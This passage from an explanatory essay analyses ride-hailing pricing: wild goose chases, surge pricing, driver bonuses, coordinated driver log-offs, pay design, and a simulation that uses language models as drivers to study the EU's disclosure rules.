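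A platform that maximised the share of drivers who are not idle would choose the bottom row, which is the worst for both riders and drivers. This is an extremal failure, because a busier fleet completes more trips as the share rises from 75 to about 88 per cent, but fewer beyond that. Someone with experience of ordinary taxis would also have good reason to trust this measure. Taxis hailed in the street don't have to drive to a pickup, so their equation is Q = (L − I)/t, and the number of trips rises in proportion to the share of taxis that are busy.

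The utilisation rate, which counts only time with a passenger aboard, is a much better measure. The table shows it as the number of drivers carrying a passenger, which rises and falls with the trip count as long as the number of drivers and the length of trips stay the same. So it matters whether a published figure for "busy" drivers includes the drive to the pickup, especially where pay depends on that figure, as in New York City's minimum-pay formula.

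The utilisation rate and the trip count are the same whether 16 drivers are idle or 9. Both cases produce 4.2 trips a minute, but riders wait 5 minutes when 16 drivers are idle and 6.7 minutes when 9 are. Over an hour, the longer pickups add 420 minutes to riders' total waiting time. At the $2.63 a minute that Castillo estimated for Houston, that time would be worth about $1,100.

The trip count also gives short and long rides equal weight. With 16 idle drivers and a pickup time of 5 minutes, the market completes 4.2 trips a minute if each lasts 15 minutes, and 5.6 if each lasts 10. The shorter trips raise the count by a third, but only 56 drivers have a passenger at any moment, compared with 63. A platform that maximised trips would therefore have a reason to favour short journeys.

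Utilisation is also flawed, because it is a poor measure of what drivers earn. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2017), two of whom worked at Uber, followed US cities week by week after sudden fare changes. Drivers' hourly earnings at first moved in the same direction as the fare, but returned to their old level within about eight weeks, mainly because utilisation changed. For example, a driver who makes $40 for each hour with a passenger aboard, and has one 60 per cent of the time, earns $24 an hour. If a fare cut reduces the $40 to $36, earnings drop to $21.60. Some drivers then work less and those who remain get more trips, until utilisation reaches 67 per cent and earnings are back to about $24. The platform's figures show a more efficient fleet, but drivers are driving more for the same hourly income.

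### Why low fares lead to collapse

The number of idle drivers depends on demand, which depends on the fare. In the next example there are still 100 drivers, and each extra minute of pickup time reduces requests by 0.2 per minute. A lower fare increases the number of people who would request a ride if the pickup time were zero.

| | High fare | Middle fare | Low fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders per minute who would request with no wait | 5.20 | 5.84 | 6.83 |
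| Pickup time (minutes) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Riders per minute lost because of the wait | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Completed trips per minute | 4.20 | 3.84 | 2.83 |

Cutting the fare from high to middle attracts 12 per cent more people, but 9 per cent fewer get a ride. The extra requests use up idle cars, so pickups take longer and each trip occupies a car for more time. Waiting times keep rising until enough people give up.

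So far the number of drivers has stayed the same, but at the low fare each driver completes 1.7 trips an hour instead of 2.5 and earns less per trip, so some will log off. If 10 of the 100 drivers leave at the middle fare, the pickup time rises from 10 minutes to about 14, and trips fall by about a fifth, from 3.84 to about 3.0 a minute. The remaining drivers then earn even less.

A platform that watches only its trip count could easily move its fare in the wrong direction. In the first table, the count is nearly the same with 25 idle drivers (3.95) as with 4 (3.84), but the fare is too high to maximise trips in the first case and too low in the second. A price cut is the usual response to falling sales, and it would make a wild goose chase worse. The platform could tell which problem it has from the number of idle cars.

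Castillo and colleagues prove that during a wild goose chase a higher price increases trips, the number of drivers working, drivers' surplus, the platform's revenue and total welfare, and that a large enough increase always ends the chase. The effect on riders as a group is less certain, because they pay more but wait less, and the balance depends on how much they value the time saved. A platform that ends up in a chase by trying to keep drivers busy has therefore failed at its own goal, whether that was trips, revenue or total welfare. This is a proxy failure by the test set out earlier, and it is unusual because correcting it would help drivers as well as the platform, and probably most riders.

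Underpricing also reduces welfare far more than overpricing does. In a version of the model fitted to Manhattan, a price 30 per cent above the best one reduces total welfare by less than 4 per cent, while a price 30 per cent below it reduces welfare by 41 per cent. The best price is only slightly above the point at which chases begin, so Castillo and colleagues conclude that a platform unsure of demand should leave a margin above that point. They also find that the revenue-maximising price is close to the best price when riders are about twice as sensitive to price as the short-run estimates of Cohen and colleagues imply. If riders are only as sensitive as those estimates imply, the revenue-maximising price is 130 per cent above the best one and reduces welfare by 28 per cent.

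### Slack in Manhattan

A market is in a wild goose chase when the ratio of idle drivers to drivers on their way to a pickup falls below a threshold. Castillo and colleagues call this ratio slack. With a pickup time of 20/√I, one per cent more idle drivers shortens pickups by half a per cent. In the row with 9 idle drivers and 28 on their way, adding one per cent to the idle drivers takes 0.09 of a driver out of service but frees 0.14 from pickups. The market gains from the change, so it is in a chase. With 16 idle and 21 on their way, the same change takes out 0.16 and frees about 0.1, so the market isn't in a chase. The threshold in this example is a slack of one half. On real streets it is between a quarter and a half, depending on traffic and on how densely cars cover the area.

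The data cover Uber's ordinary and pooled rides in Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017, in half-hour periods. Castillo and colleagues, one of whom worked at Uber, sorted the periods into five groups by the number of drivers at work, to compare periods with similar supply. As the model predicts, the number of trips rose with the expected pickup time up to about five minutes and then fell. The decline was clearest in the three groups with the fewest drivers, while at the busiest times the number of trips levelled off instead of falling.

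Slack was below a half in 11.4 per cent of the periods and below a quarter in 1.36 per cent. Service got worse quickly as slack fell towards a half. Pickup times jumped, more people opened the app and found no car nearby, and a growing share of requests ended without a trip, mostly because the rider cancelled. In periods with plenty of slack, that share stayed between 10 and 15 per cent.

Some of this is true by definition, as the draft acknowledges, because a period with few idle cars must also have long pickups. The better evidence for the theory is that service changed abruptly near the predicted value. But Uber's surge pricing almost always prevented severe chases in Manhattan, so few were observed, and the 41 per cent loss comes from the model rather than from data on the city.

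In the same data, the surge multiplier was almost always 1 when slack was above 1, and it rose steeply only when slack fell below about 0.3, well after service had begun to worsen. Uber's algorithm therefore probably responded to slack or to something closely related to it, but it seems to have responded too late. Castillo and colleagues suggest that Uber would gain from a stronger reaction when slack is between 0.5 and 0.3.

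All these figures come from a July 2017 draft. The published version, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025), has the same main conclusions.

### Ways to avoid a wild goose chase

A platform could drop surge pricing and charge one high price at all times, but riders would lose the lower prices at quieter times. In the draft's calculations for the week's daytime and evening hours, the best single price was at the 92nd percentile of surge prices, higher than the best surge price in all but seven hours. In a simpler comparison of late morning with early evening, the evening surge price was only 3 per cent above the best single price, while the late-morning surge price was 38 per cent below it. If the platform instead charged the average of the two surge prices all day, the evening market would fall into a chase and total welfare would drop by 17 per cent.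 In a street-hail taxi market, the same policy would reduce welfare by 0.3 per cent. Surge pricing benefited riders in Castillo's Houston study because a single price has to be high enough to prevent chases at busy times.

Rationing also works. At the low fare in the example above, the platform could refuse enough requests to keep 16 drivers idle. Pickups would take 5 minutes, so 5.83 riders a minute would request a ride and the platform would have to turn away 28 per cent of them. It would complete 4.20 trips a minute instead of 2.83, an increase of nearly half. A platform that judged the change by its completion rate would reject it, because the rate would fall from 100 per cent to 72 per cent.

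Random refusals turn riders away regardless of how much they want the trip. A higher fare that produces the same number of trips turns away the riders least willing to pay, although in an emergency like the Sydney siege those may not be the ones who need the trip least.

A platform can also refuse requests selectively. A maximum dispatch radius rejects only requests whose nearest car is far away, which are the trips that tie up a driver for longest. Uber had a limit of roughly 20 minutes at the time of the draft, but used it to prevent extreme cases and did not tighten it when cars were scarce. With a smaller radius, some riders would get no car or would wait in a queue without knowing when one might come. Uber's product managers told Castillo and colleagues that they were reluctant to stop showing riders their car as soon as they request it. Riders in a queue can also switch to a competitor's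 app.

The draft discusses several smaller adjustments, such as assigning drivers who are about to finish a trip nearby, or swapping assignments when a closer car becomes free. Charging riders for the pickup as well as the journey would make them pay for the car time they use, but people would resent a higher fare for a longer wait. Korolko and colleagues studied a scheme inspired by Uber's Express Pool, a shared service whose riders wait and walk a little before the platform assigns a car. Using Uber data, they found that varying the wait along with the price made prices steadier and increased trips and welfare. In the published article, Castillo and colleagues agree that some changes to matching can prevent wild goose chases, but they find that surge pricing performs better.

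### One ratio, several markets

The supply ratio, requests divided by cars, is probably the most common explanation of surge pricing. A platform that targets a ratio of 1 can also go wrong even when it counts both correctly. An area with 120 requests and 80 cars has a ratio of 1.5. The platform can bring the ratio down to 1 by pricing out 40 riders or by attracting 40 drivers, but attracting drivers serves 120 riders instead of 80.

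In practice a higher fare does some of each. The table shows the multiplier that would balance the area for three assumed driver responses, using the rider elasticity of −0.55 that Cohen and colleagues measured.

| Extra cars for a 1% higher fare | Multiplier that gives a ratio of 1 | Riders priced out | Cars attracted | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.09 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 1.47 | 23 | 17 | 97 |
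| 1% | 1.30 | 16 | 24 | 104 |

Where drivers do not respond, the price more than doubles, a third of riders give up, and no extra rides take place. The platform would record a successful rebalancing in all three rows.

The supply ratio also depends on how long requests are counted, because it compares requests over a period with cars at a single moment. In the first table, the market with 4 idle drivers is deep in a wild goose chase, with 3.84 requests a minute. Its ratio is 0.96 if requests are counted over one minute, which suggests that there are enough cars, but 4.8 if they are counted over five. The healthy market with 16 idle drivers has a five-minute ratio of 1.3, which looks like a shortage. A ratio of 1 therefore has no special meaning until the platform has checked it against pickup times. Slack avoids this problem because it compares two groups of drivers at the same moment.

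### How far prices move drivers

The best evidence that drivers follow surge prices comes from a technical fault that temporarily hid Uber's heatmap of surge prices from some drivers in ten large cities, but not others. In *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) compared how the two groups' behaviour changed and found that seeing the map explained 10 to 60 per cent of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. It drew drivers towards areas with higher prices and increased their revenue from surged trips by up to 70 per cent.

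These effects are large, and the comparison is more credible than most because the fault, not the drivers' own choice, determined who could see the map. But Lu and colleagues measured how seeing the map affects an individual driver while surge pricing continued for everyone. Some of the extra revenue may have come from trips that drivers without the map would otherwise have taken. Lu and colleagues inferred from these movements that waiting times and welfare improve for both riders and drivers.

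The result can be reconciled with the weak driver response that Chen and colleagues observed, despite the apparent conflict. The map may strongly influence drivers who are already deciding where to go, but only idle drivers make that decision, and few are idle when cars are scarce. They also need time to arrive, and many of the surges in that study ended within minutes. Castillo's estimate for Houston lies between the two findings. Over a few minutes, then, a falling supply ratio mostly reflects riders who have given up. Over weeks, drivers respond far more, and Hall, Horton and Knoepfle describe their labour supply as highly elastic.

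The additional drivers may not be the ones the platform most needs. *The effects of surge pricing on driver behavior in the ride‐sharing market* (2023) studies a Chinese company that introduced surge pricing in two cities at different times, and compares the city that had it with the one that did not yet. South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that part-time drivers in Guangzhou and Shenzhen worked more and could pick the best-paid hours, while full-time drivers were discouraged and earned less. If full-timers leave as a result, the supply ratio will fall on Tuesday morning, even if part-timers keep it up on Friday evening.

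### Prices around a shortage

Besbes, Castro and Lobel (2021), in *Surge Pricing and Its Spatial Supply Response*, show why raising the price only where there is a shortage is usually not a platform's most profitable response. In their model, a platform sets a price at every location to maximise revenue. Drivers then decide where to go by weighing the price at each place against the cost of getting there and the number of other drivers who will be competing for the same riders.

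For example, suppose drivers are spread evenly along a long street with a stadium in the middle. When a match ends, demand at the stadium jumps. If the platform raises the price only at the stadium, nearby drivers come, but those further away stay where they are because the trip isn't worth making. To bring in drivers from further out, the platform can also make their present locations less attractive. In the best solution, it sets the price in a band on each side of the stadium so high that nobody there requests a ride, so drivers in the band have no reason to stay. A price of zero there would have the same effect.

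But they could drive away from the stadium instead, so the platform has to make conditions worse on the far side of the band as well. Some drivers there move away from the stadium and overcrowd the places they reach. The most profitable response to a shortage therefore sends some drivers away from it, and drivers in these outer areas earn less than they did before the match ended.

In one numerical case, this policy brings 19 per cent more drivers to the centre of demand than changing the price only there, and the price at the centre is about 4 per cent lower. Across 27 combinations of supply and demand, revenue was between 2 and 14 per cent higher. Besbes and colleagues measured these gains only over the part of the city where the two policies differ, so the gain for a whole city would be smaller.

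A map of supply ratios would not show the harm to riders. In the band where the price is prohibitive, there are no requests and no cars, so the platform records no shortage, even though everyone there who wanted a ride went without. If the platform wants revenue, treating each shortage separately is a proxy failure, which the better policy corrects. But the correction creates a conflict of interest between the platform and the riders and drivers in the band.

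The model makes strong assumptions. The number of drivers is fixed, so higher pay can't bring anyone online. The model also assumes that each driver moves only once and that the platform maximises revenue. The numerical results are for a one-dimensional city. There is no public evidence that Uber or Lyft deliberately makes some areas unattractive to move drivers elsewhere.

### Where to spend a bonus

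Platforms can also pay drivers a bonus without changing the rider's fare. Here too, the size of a shortage is an unreliable guide to whether the bonus will make money, mainly because the bonus goes to every driver in the zone who gets a trip, including those who would have had one anyway. Suppose two zones each have a supply ratio of 2, with 40 requests and 20 drivers in zone A, and 12 requests and 6 drivers in zone B. A $3 bonus would bring 5 more drivers to either zone, and each extra trip is worth $10 to the platform before the bonus. The platform gains 5 × $7 = $35 from the new trips in each zone, but it also pays $60 in bonuses to the drivers already in zone A and $18 to those already in zone B. The bonus therefore makes $17 in zone B but loses $25 in zone A, even though the shortage there is much larger.

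Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*, extend this reasoning to a whole city. One of the team works at Lyft. Their model covers drivers who are online and "latent" drivers, who are offline or working for a competitor. Online drivers can stay, move to a neighbouring zone or leave, and latent drivers can come online, with probabilities that depend on the bonuses. The platform then matches drivers to requests in the most profitable way. For a small increase in the bonus in one zone,

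change in profit = attraction + retention + activation − (1 + λ) × q.

Attraction is the value of drivers who come from other zones, minus what they would have been worth elsewhere. Retention is the value of drivers who would otherwise have left, and activation is the value of latent drivers who come online. The last term is the cost, where q is the number of drivers in the zone who get a trip and λ is the value of one more dollar in the bonus budget. The size of the shortage enters the equation only through its effect on what another driver is worth.

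Whether a small bonus pays for itself can depend heavily on the ratio of online drivers to latent ones. In a simplified case with one zone and the study's standard settings, about 12 per cent of latent drivers would come online without a bonus. If there are as many online drivers as latent ones, a small bonus pays for itself when a trip is worth more than about 7 to the platform. If there are three times as many online drivers as latent ones, the trip has to be worth nearly 20.

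To find a good set of bonuses, Xu and colleagues start with one map of bonuses, predict how drivers will respond, solve the matching problem and calculate the value of a small change to the bonus in each zone. They then adjust the bonuses and repeat. Bonuses in neighbouring zones can differ only by a limited amount. They compared this method with several others, including paying no bonuses and a one-step rule that ranks zones by their shortage, the value of their best trip and the responsiveness of drivers.

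In artificial cities, the new method earned up to 19.37 per cent more profit than the best alternative. In a city of 150 zones, its gain over paying no bonuses ranged from 62 per cent, with one online driver for every five requests, to 13 per cent, with more drivers than requests. The shortage-based rule earned less than paying no bonuses in ten of the eleven market conditions tested in that city. Its profit was 18 per cent lower than with no bonuses when there were equal numbers of drivers and requests.

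The rule performed much better on data from New York, where it beat paying no bonuses in all nine tests, by about a quarter or more. The new method added only another 2.38 to 8.43 per cent, so a ranking based largely on shortages captured most of the available gain in the more realistic setting. This is possibly because the New York tests spread a few hundred drivers over about 1,400 zones, so many zones with a shortage had few or no drivers who would collect the bonus without doing anything different. The rule's design may also partly explain its failure in the artificial cities. It sets all the bonuses in one step, and because the model caps total payments, generous bonuses can exhaust the budget and leave drivers without a trip.

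The New York tests are also only partly realistic. They use yellow-taxi records from 2015 and count pickups in a two-minute period as demand, which leaves out everyone who failed to find a taxi. Xu and colleagues estimated the number of available drivers from how many passengers got out in the previous minute, and assumed the number of latent drivers, the value of each trip and the strength of drivers' responses. When they changed the response settings at random by up to 50 per cent, average profit fell by no more than 3.25 per cent. This suggests that errors of that size in the settings would reduce profit only slightly, but it doesn't show that drivers behave as the model assumes.

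The model also covers only a single period, so it cannot show whether drivers who chase a bonus and fail to get a trip will ignore the next one. It maximises only the platform's profit and treats driver pay purely as a cost. Two maps that earn the same profit therefore rank equally, even if one leaves drivers better paid.

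## Drivers who respond to the pricing rule

Drivers who understand the pricing rule can profit from it in two ways besides driving to areas short of cars. They can log off together, so that the app records a shortage and raises the fare. They can also stay online and refuse the trips that the rule underpays. Logging off together distorts the platform's measurement of supply, while refusing trips exploits a mistake in the pay rule, so fixing one problem may not fix the other.

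### A game for two drivers

The number of drivers online is a proxy for the number who could take a trip, and drivers can change it by tapping a button, which makes a log-off an adversarial failure. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, work out when logging off pays. In their simplest model, two drivers compete for D riders, where D is an average between one and two. If fewer than D drivers are online,

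fare = base fare + maximum surge fee × (D − S) / D

where S is the number online. Otherwise riders pay only the base fare. A driver who has logged off can return and accept a rider before the algorithm lowers the price again.

Suppose the base fare is $10, the maximum surge fee is $20 and D is 1.5. If both drivers stay online, the fare is $10 and each finds a rider three times out of four, earning $7.50 on average. If one logs off, the fare rises to $16.67. The driver who stayed online takes the first rider, and the other returns and finds a second rider half the time, earning $8.33 on average. If both log off, the fare reaches $30 and each earns $22.50 on average. The table gives one driver's average earnings at this level of demand and at a lower one.

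| | Other driver stays online | Other driver logs off |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 1.5: stay online | $7.50 | $16.67 |
| Demand 1.5: log off | $8.33 | $22.50 |
| Demand 1.1: stay online | $5.50 | $11.82 |
| Demand 1.1: log off | $1.18 | $16.50 |

At a demand of 1.5, logging off pays more whatever the other driver does, so the two need no agreement. At 1.1, it pays more only if the other driver logs off too, because a driver who logs off alone will probably find no rider left. Each therefore has to trust the other. With these fares, that trust is unnecessary once demand passes about 1.45.

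The examples so far assume that riders accept any fare. Suppose instead that each dollar of surge turns away 3 per cent of them. At a demand of 1.5, two drivers who both log off now earn $9 each, because few riders will pay $30. If only one logs off, that driver earns $3.33 and the one who stays online still earns $16.67. Each driver is better off online whatever the other does, even though both would earn more by logging off together ($9) than by both staying online ($7.50). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to break an agreement that would benefit both.

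Larger groups have a similar problem, because one driver's absence barely moves the price. Schröder and colleagues derive a limit on group size for the case of one rider per driver. With the same fares, and if each dollar of surge drives away 1 per cent of riders, a driver who logs off alone gains only in a group of fewer than eight. In a bigger group, drivers must cooperate for log-offs to happen, and those who stay online while the others log off earn the most.

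### Reagan National Airport

For years, drivers discussed online how to trigger surge pricing by logging off together. *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017) describes research by Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson, who found drivers organising mass "switch-offs". On one forum, a driver told colleagues to stay logged off until the surge began. Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week. The posts show that drivers understood the rule, but not how often logging off triggered a surge.

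Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, turned off their apps at the same moment several times a night, according to a 2019 ABC News report quoted in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022). They waited a minute or two, then came back online once the fare had risen. The cars never left the airport, so the real supply didn't change.

Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour in Uber's prices. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, they collected about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents, checking each route every 2 to 30 seconds. They subtracted the ordinary fare, which rises with traffic, to isolate the surge fee. On 4 June, trips from Reagan National had long surges in both rush hours, when drivers spend more time in traffic and fewer are free. There were also repeated short surges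 from about 7 p.m. to 3 a.m., each lasting about 20 minutes and adding about $10.

Arriving passengers did not explain the evening surges well. The correlation between the surge fee and the number of seats on recently landed planes was at most 0.31 that evening and about 0.39 on other days, where 1 is a perfect match. Taxi records from 2017 showed fairly steady demand through the day, at least from Monday to Wednesday. Uber Black, the premium service, had almost no surges at the same airport on the same day. These findings suggest that the surges came from changes in the supply of UberX drivers. Combined with the news report, they make log-offs the most likely cause at Reagan National.

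The evidence from other cities is weaker. Schröder and colleagues measured the size and frequency of sudden price changes on each route, and found patterns like Reagan National's in cities including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. But the routes did not fall into separate groups, and two that met the criteria, in Los Angeles and Lisbon, did not have strong and frequent surges. All 12 routes from train stations had fairly strong surges, which a trainload of passengers could cause even if drivers did nothing to raise prices.

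Prices alone do not reveal the cause of a surge, because the same spike can follow a log-off, a burst of demand or a period when most cars are out on trips. A pricing algorithm can also swing up and down by itself, as in the earlier example of forecasts that change their own data. Yu and colleagues cite work by Daniel Freund and Garrett van Ryzin in which a rule with only two prices, high and low, produces cycles in driver supply even when drivers do not act strategically. Schröder and colleagues accept that their data do not directly prove that drivers caused the surges elsewhere, though they consider it likely. Settling the question would require records of when each driver's app was on, which the platforms hold.

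The team also simulated an airport with 160 drivers, two ride requests a minute and trips that take half an hour there and back. If everyone stays online, about 100 drivers are waiting at any time, the fare stays at $16 and drivers average $12 an hour. Drivers as a group earn most when 91 of them are offline. The fare then rises to about $27, nearly 30 per cent of riders give up, and average earnings reach $14.39 an hour. Since drivers who stayed offline all evening would earn nothing, the simulation limits each absence to 20 minutes, which produces a series of short surges like those at Reagan National. Because that limit determines how long the simulated surges last, the similar length is not independent evidence. The log-offs in the news report took a minute or two.

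Whether this is a proxy failure depends on the platform's goal. In the simulated airport, total fares rise by a fifth, so a platform with a fixed percentage commission would earn a fifth more that evening. If it cared only about that evening's revenue, it would have no reason to stop drivers from logging off. A platform that wanted completed trips or reliable service would stop them if it could.

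### Price cycles

Yu and colleagues examine what happens when drivers routinely log off. In their model, drivers and riders arrive in one area at a steady rate, and the platform aims to maximise total welfare. The platform lowers the price when it sees more drivers than it needs and raises the price when it sees too few. It can change the price only gradually, and it cannot see how many drivers are waiting offline.

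In one of their examples, one driver and five riders arrive per minute (taking the model's unit of time as a minute), and the most each rider would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best steady price is 80, at which one rider in five requests a trip and every arriving driver gets one. Suppose all drivers log off when the price drops to 30 and return when it reaches 90. With nobody online, the platform raises the price by 10 a minute. After six minutes the price reaches 90 and all the drivers come online, including the six who arrived in the meantime. The platform now has too many cars and cuts the price back to 30 over the next six minutes, when the remaining drivers log off again.

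The cycle is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver can do better by changing only their own behaviour. A driver who returns early is the only car online, so the average pickup is a long drive away. A driver who logs off early loses more from the longer wait for the next peak than they gain by avoiding the low fares.

But drivers as a group lose heavily. Twelve drivers arrive in each 12-minute cycle, and all of them have to find riders in the six minutes when drivers are online. The platform must attract riders twice as fast as at the steady price, so it has to set much lower fares. Many more riders take trips at 40 than at 90, so the average trip pays only about 53.

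| Surplus per minute | Steady price | Price cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 73 | 16 |
| Riders | 10 | 24 |
| Total welfare | 83 | 40 |

Riders as a group gain because those who get a trip pay less. The gain is too large in the model, which assumes that anyone who finds no driver online leaves at once and so loses no time waiting. The loss to drivers holds more generally. Yu and colleagues prove that, with a high enough density of cars and a common assumption about what riders will pay, every stable cycle leaves drivers with less in total than the best steady price would.

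This seems to contradict the simulated airport, where drivers gained a fifth. The main difference is how far the price can fall. At the airport it never drops below the base fare, so drivers risk little by forcing it up. In Yu and colleagues' model, the platform discounts steeply to find riders for the crowd of returning drivers, and most trips take place at the discounted prices. Drivers who organise log-offs may therefore notice the peak fare and overlook the cycle's effect on their average pay.

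A price floor can prevent these cycles. If the price rises and falls at the same speed, drivers are online for half of each cycle and must find riders at twice the normal rate. In the example, requests reach twice the normal rate at a price of 60. If the price never goes below 60, the backlog of drivers keeps growing and the cycle cannot repeat. Any floor between 60 and the steady price of 80 works, but it limits the discounts the platform can offer when it really has too many drivers.

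Yu and colleagues also consider slower price increases, which would make waiting offline less rewarding. For a driver who makes $20 an hour, the price could rise by no more than about 33 cents a minute, and a platform limited to that rate could hardly respond to a real shortage. The price floor rules out only cycles in which drivers log off at one price and return at another. The base fare at the simulated airport is already a price floor, and drivers there still gain from cooperating.

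### When log-offs fail

In the models, log-offs are hardest to sustain when riders have good alternatives, when there are few riders for each driver, or when a large group has to cooperate but can't punish drivers who stay online. Schröder and colleagues therefore recommend shared rides, which reduce the number of cars needed, and better public transport, which makes riders more sensitive to price. They doubt that a legal cap on surge would help, because a cooperating group could keep more drivers offline to reach the same fare.

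Two 2023 papers by Jiaru Bai, Sebastian Heese and Manish Tripathy, both cited in Wang and Fielbaum's *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), study deterrence directly. One, with Bai as first author, models providers who hide their availability to trigger a surge, and derives a condition under which such collusion is unprofitable. The other, led by Tripathy, analyses coordinated log-offs by drivers who know the surge rule, and proposes a bonus or a freeze period as a remedy.

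In the two-driver game, at a demand of 1.5, a driver gains $5.83 by logging off if the other driver also logs off, and 83 cents if the other stays online. A $6 bonus for staying online would therefore keep both drivers online, but the platform would have to pay it to both whenever demand was high, even if they had not planned to log off. Drivers gain from logging off only if they can return before the surge ends, because otherwise they would miss the higher fare.

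### Why a multiplier penalises short trips

Drivers can choose among trips without anyone's cooperation. Garg and Nazerzadeh show that a surge multiplier gives drivers a reason to refuse short trips during a surge, even though every trip pays the same rate per minute. The rate is set when a trip begins, so a long trip keeps paying the surge rate even if the surge ends partway through. A driver who takes a short trip may finish it after the surge is over and return to ordinary pay.

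Suppose trips normally pay 50 cents a minute and a multiplier of 2 raises this to $1. Outside surges, a driver averages 40 cents a minute, including time spent waiting. A surge has ten minutes left when a driver receives a request for a ten-minute trip. The driver can accept it, or decline it and hope for a 40-minute trip, which would come five minutes later, if at all. The table shows earnings over the next 45 minutes under the multiplier and under a flat bonus of $12.50 a trip. If short and long trips are equally common, the two schemes cost the platform the same.

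| | Multiplier of 2 | Flat bonus of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the short trip | $24.00 | $31.50 |
| Refuse it and get the long trip | $40.00 | $32.50 |
| Refuse it and get no trip before the surge ends | $14.00 | $14.00 |
| Chance of a long trip above which refusing pays | 38% | 95% |

Under the multiplier, refusing makes sense if the driver has a better than 38 per cent chance of getting the long trip, whereas under the flat bonus the driver would have to be almost certain of getting it. The multiplier uses trip length as a proxy for what a trip costs the driver, but during a surge this leaves out the lost chance to start another well-paid trip before the surge ends.

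When a driver refuses a short trip, the request goes to another driver and the rider waits longer. Drivers who don't refuse such trips end up with more of the badly paid ones. The platform can correct this without spending more on pay, so the refusals are a proxy failure for a platform that wants riders picked up promptly.

### Pay that makes every trip worth accepting

Garg and Nazerzadeh look for incentive-compatible pay, under which a driver earns most by accepting every trip. They model one driver working through ordinary periods and surges that begin and end at random. If conditions never changed, a constant rate per minute would be enough, because refusing a trip would only add waiting time. When surges come and go, a constant rate can lead drivers to refuse short trips during a surge and to refuse long trips just before one so that they are free for the higher pay.

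For trips that begin during a surge, the solution has the form

pay = m × length + z × q(length)

where m is a rate per minute, z is a dollar amount and q is the probability that the surge is off when the trip ends. If surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them an hour, q is about 0.31 for a six-minute trip, 0.73 for a half-hour trip and 0.80 for an hour-long one. The second part of the pay therefore grows quickly at first and then levels off. For all but the shortest trips, the formula is close to a rate per minute plus a fixed sum, which is how the flat bonus works.

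The flat bonus only approximates the exact formula. It pays too much for short trips and too little for long ones, so in some conditions drivers do best to refuse medium or long trips. When a surge lasts for hours, the multiplier can work better, because a driver who finishes a short trip can still expect another at surge rates. If surges pay far more than ordinary periods, no pay rule in the model can get drivers to accept every long trip outside surges.

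Garg and Nazerzadeh first tested the two designs by calculating the driver's most profitable strategy under a range of market conditions. In the conditions they consider typical, surges are short, earnings are up to three times the ordinary level, and a driver completes one or two trips per surge. The flat bonus was incentive compatible in much more of this range than the multiplier.

They then used records from RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing service in Texas that paid drivers through a multiplier. The data covered 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers between February and April 2017. For each trip, they looked for another driver who had recently finished a trip nearby and was still free. They estimated the value of accepting the trip from the difference between the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes. Under the multiplier, only long trips became more valuable as the surge increased.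 When the surge was high, drivers offered a short trip would often have earned more by refusing it.

The researchers recalculated each driver's pay with a flat bonus, keeping total spending the same at every surge level. Trips of all lengths became more valuable as the surge increased, and short trips during high surges were worth about $15 an hour more than under the multiplier. But no RideAustin driver worked under the flat bonus, so the calculation assumes that drivers would have behaved as they did under the multiplier. It also relies on comparisons with free drivers nearby, who are imperfect substitutes for the same driver making a different choice. The records still support the central claim that a multiplier can make short surge trips not worth taking.

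Uber's switch from the multiplier to the flat bonus followed this reasoning. Garg and Nazerzadeh write that their theory informed the new design, and because Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, this is good evidence of what the company intended. Their trip data come from another company, so they don't show how the change worked at Uber. Uber has since moved drivers to upfront fares. Outsiders don't have the formula for these fares, so they can't check whether accepting every trip is still a driver's best choice.

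The flat bonus also does nothing to prevent log-offs. The model considers one driver who cannot influence when a surge begins. A pay rule can therefore be incentive compatible for each driver acting alone and still reward a group that creates a surge by logging off.

### Pay that depends on the destination

Neither design accounts for where a trip ends. A ride to a quiet suburb may leave the driver with a long unpaid drive back, while a ride of the same length to a stadium may end just as the crowd comes out. Hongyao Ma, Fei Fang and David Parkes proposed an alternative in their 2018 paper, "Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms". As Garg and Nazerzadeh describe it, the platform solves a single optimisation problem for the whole network and sets prices that vary smoothly across space and time. Those prices maximise welfare, and drivers do best by accepting every trip the platform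 assigns.

Smooth prices remove the sudden differences that tempt drivers to chase a surge in the next neighbourhood or log off shortly before a concert ends. The proposal's main weakness is that it assumes the platform knows future demand exactly. Its prices also depend on both the pickup and drop-off locations, so Uber could not show them to drivers as one number per area on a heatmap. Garg and Nazerzadeh's scheme allows for random demand but ignores location.

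### Telling drivers the rules

European law now requires platforms to explain their pricing to drivers, even though log-offs and trip selection both depend on drivers knowing something about the rule. Wang and Fielbaum summarise the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, which member states had to write into national law by December 2026. Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions, how important each one is, and how a worker's own behaviour affects the outcome. The rules cover pay and the pricing of tasks. Platforms have to explain their systems in plain language but don't have to publish formulas.

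In October 2026, Wang and Fielbaum reported a simulation of what drivers might do with this information. They replaced each driver with a language model and told it to maximise its own net income. The main experiment had 500 drivers in Manhattan and 52,461 ride requests sampled from taxi records for one day in March 2016. The models could always see market conditions and their own recent history. In one of the two versions, they also received a plain-language description of the rules, written to the directive's standard.

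The experiment compared two ways of choosing where to send drivers with repositioning offers, which pay idle drivers to move to another zone. A reactive policy counts the requests that each zone has just lost for lack of a car and pays drivers to go to the zones with lost requests. An anticipatory policy forecasts demand and makes an offer only if the predicted extra commission exceeds the payment.

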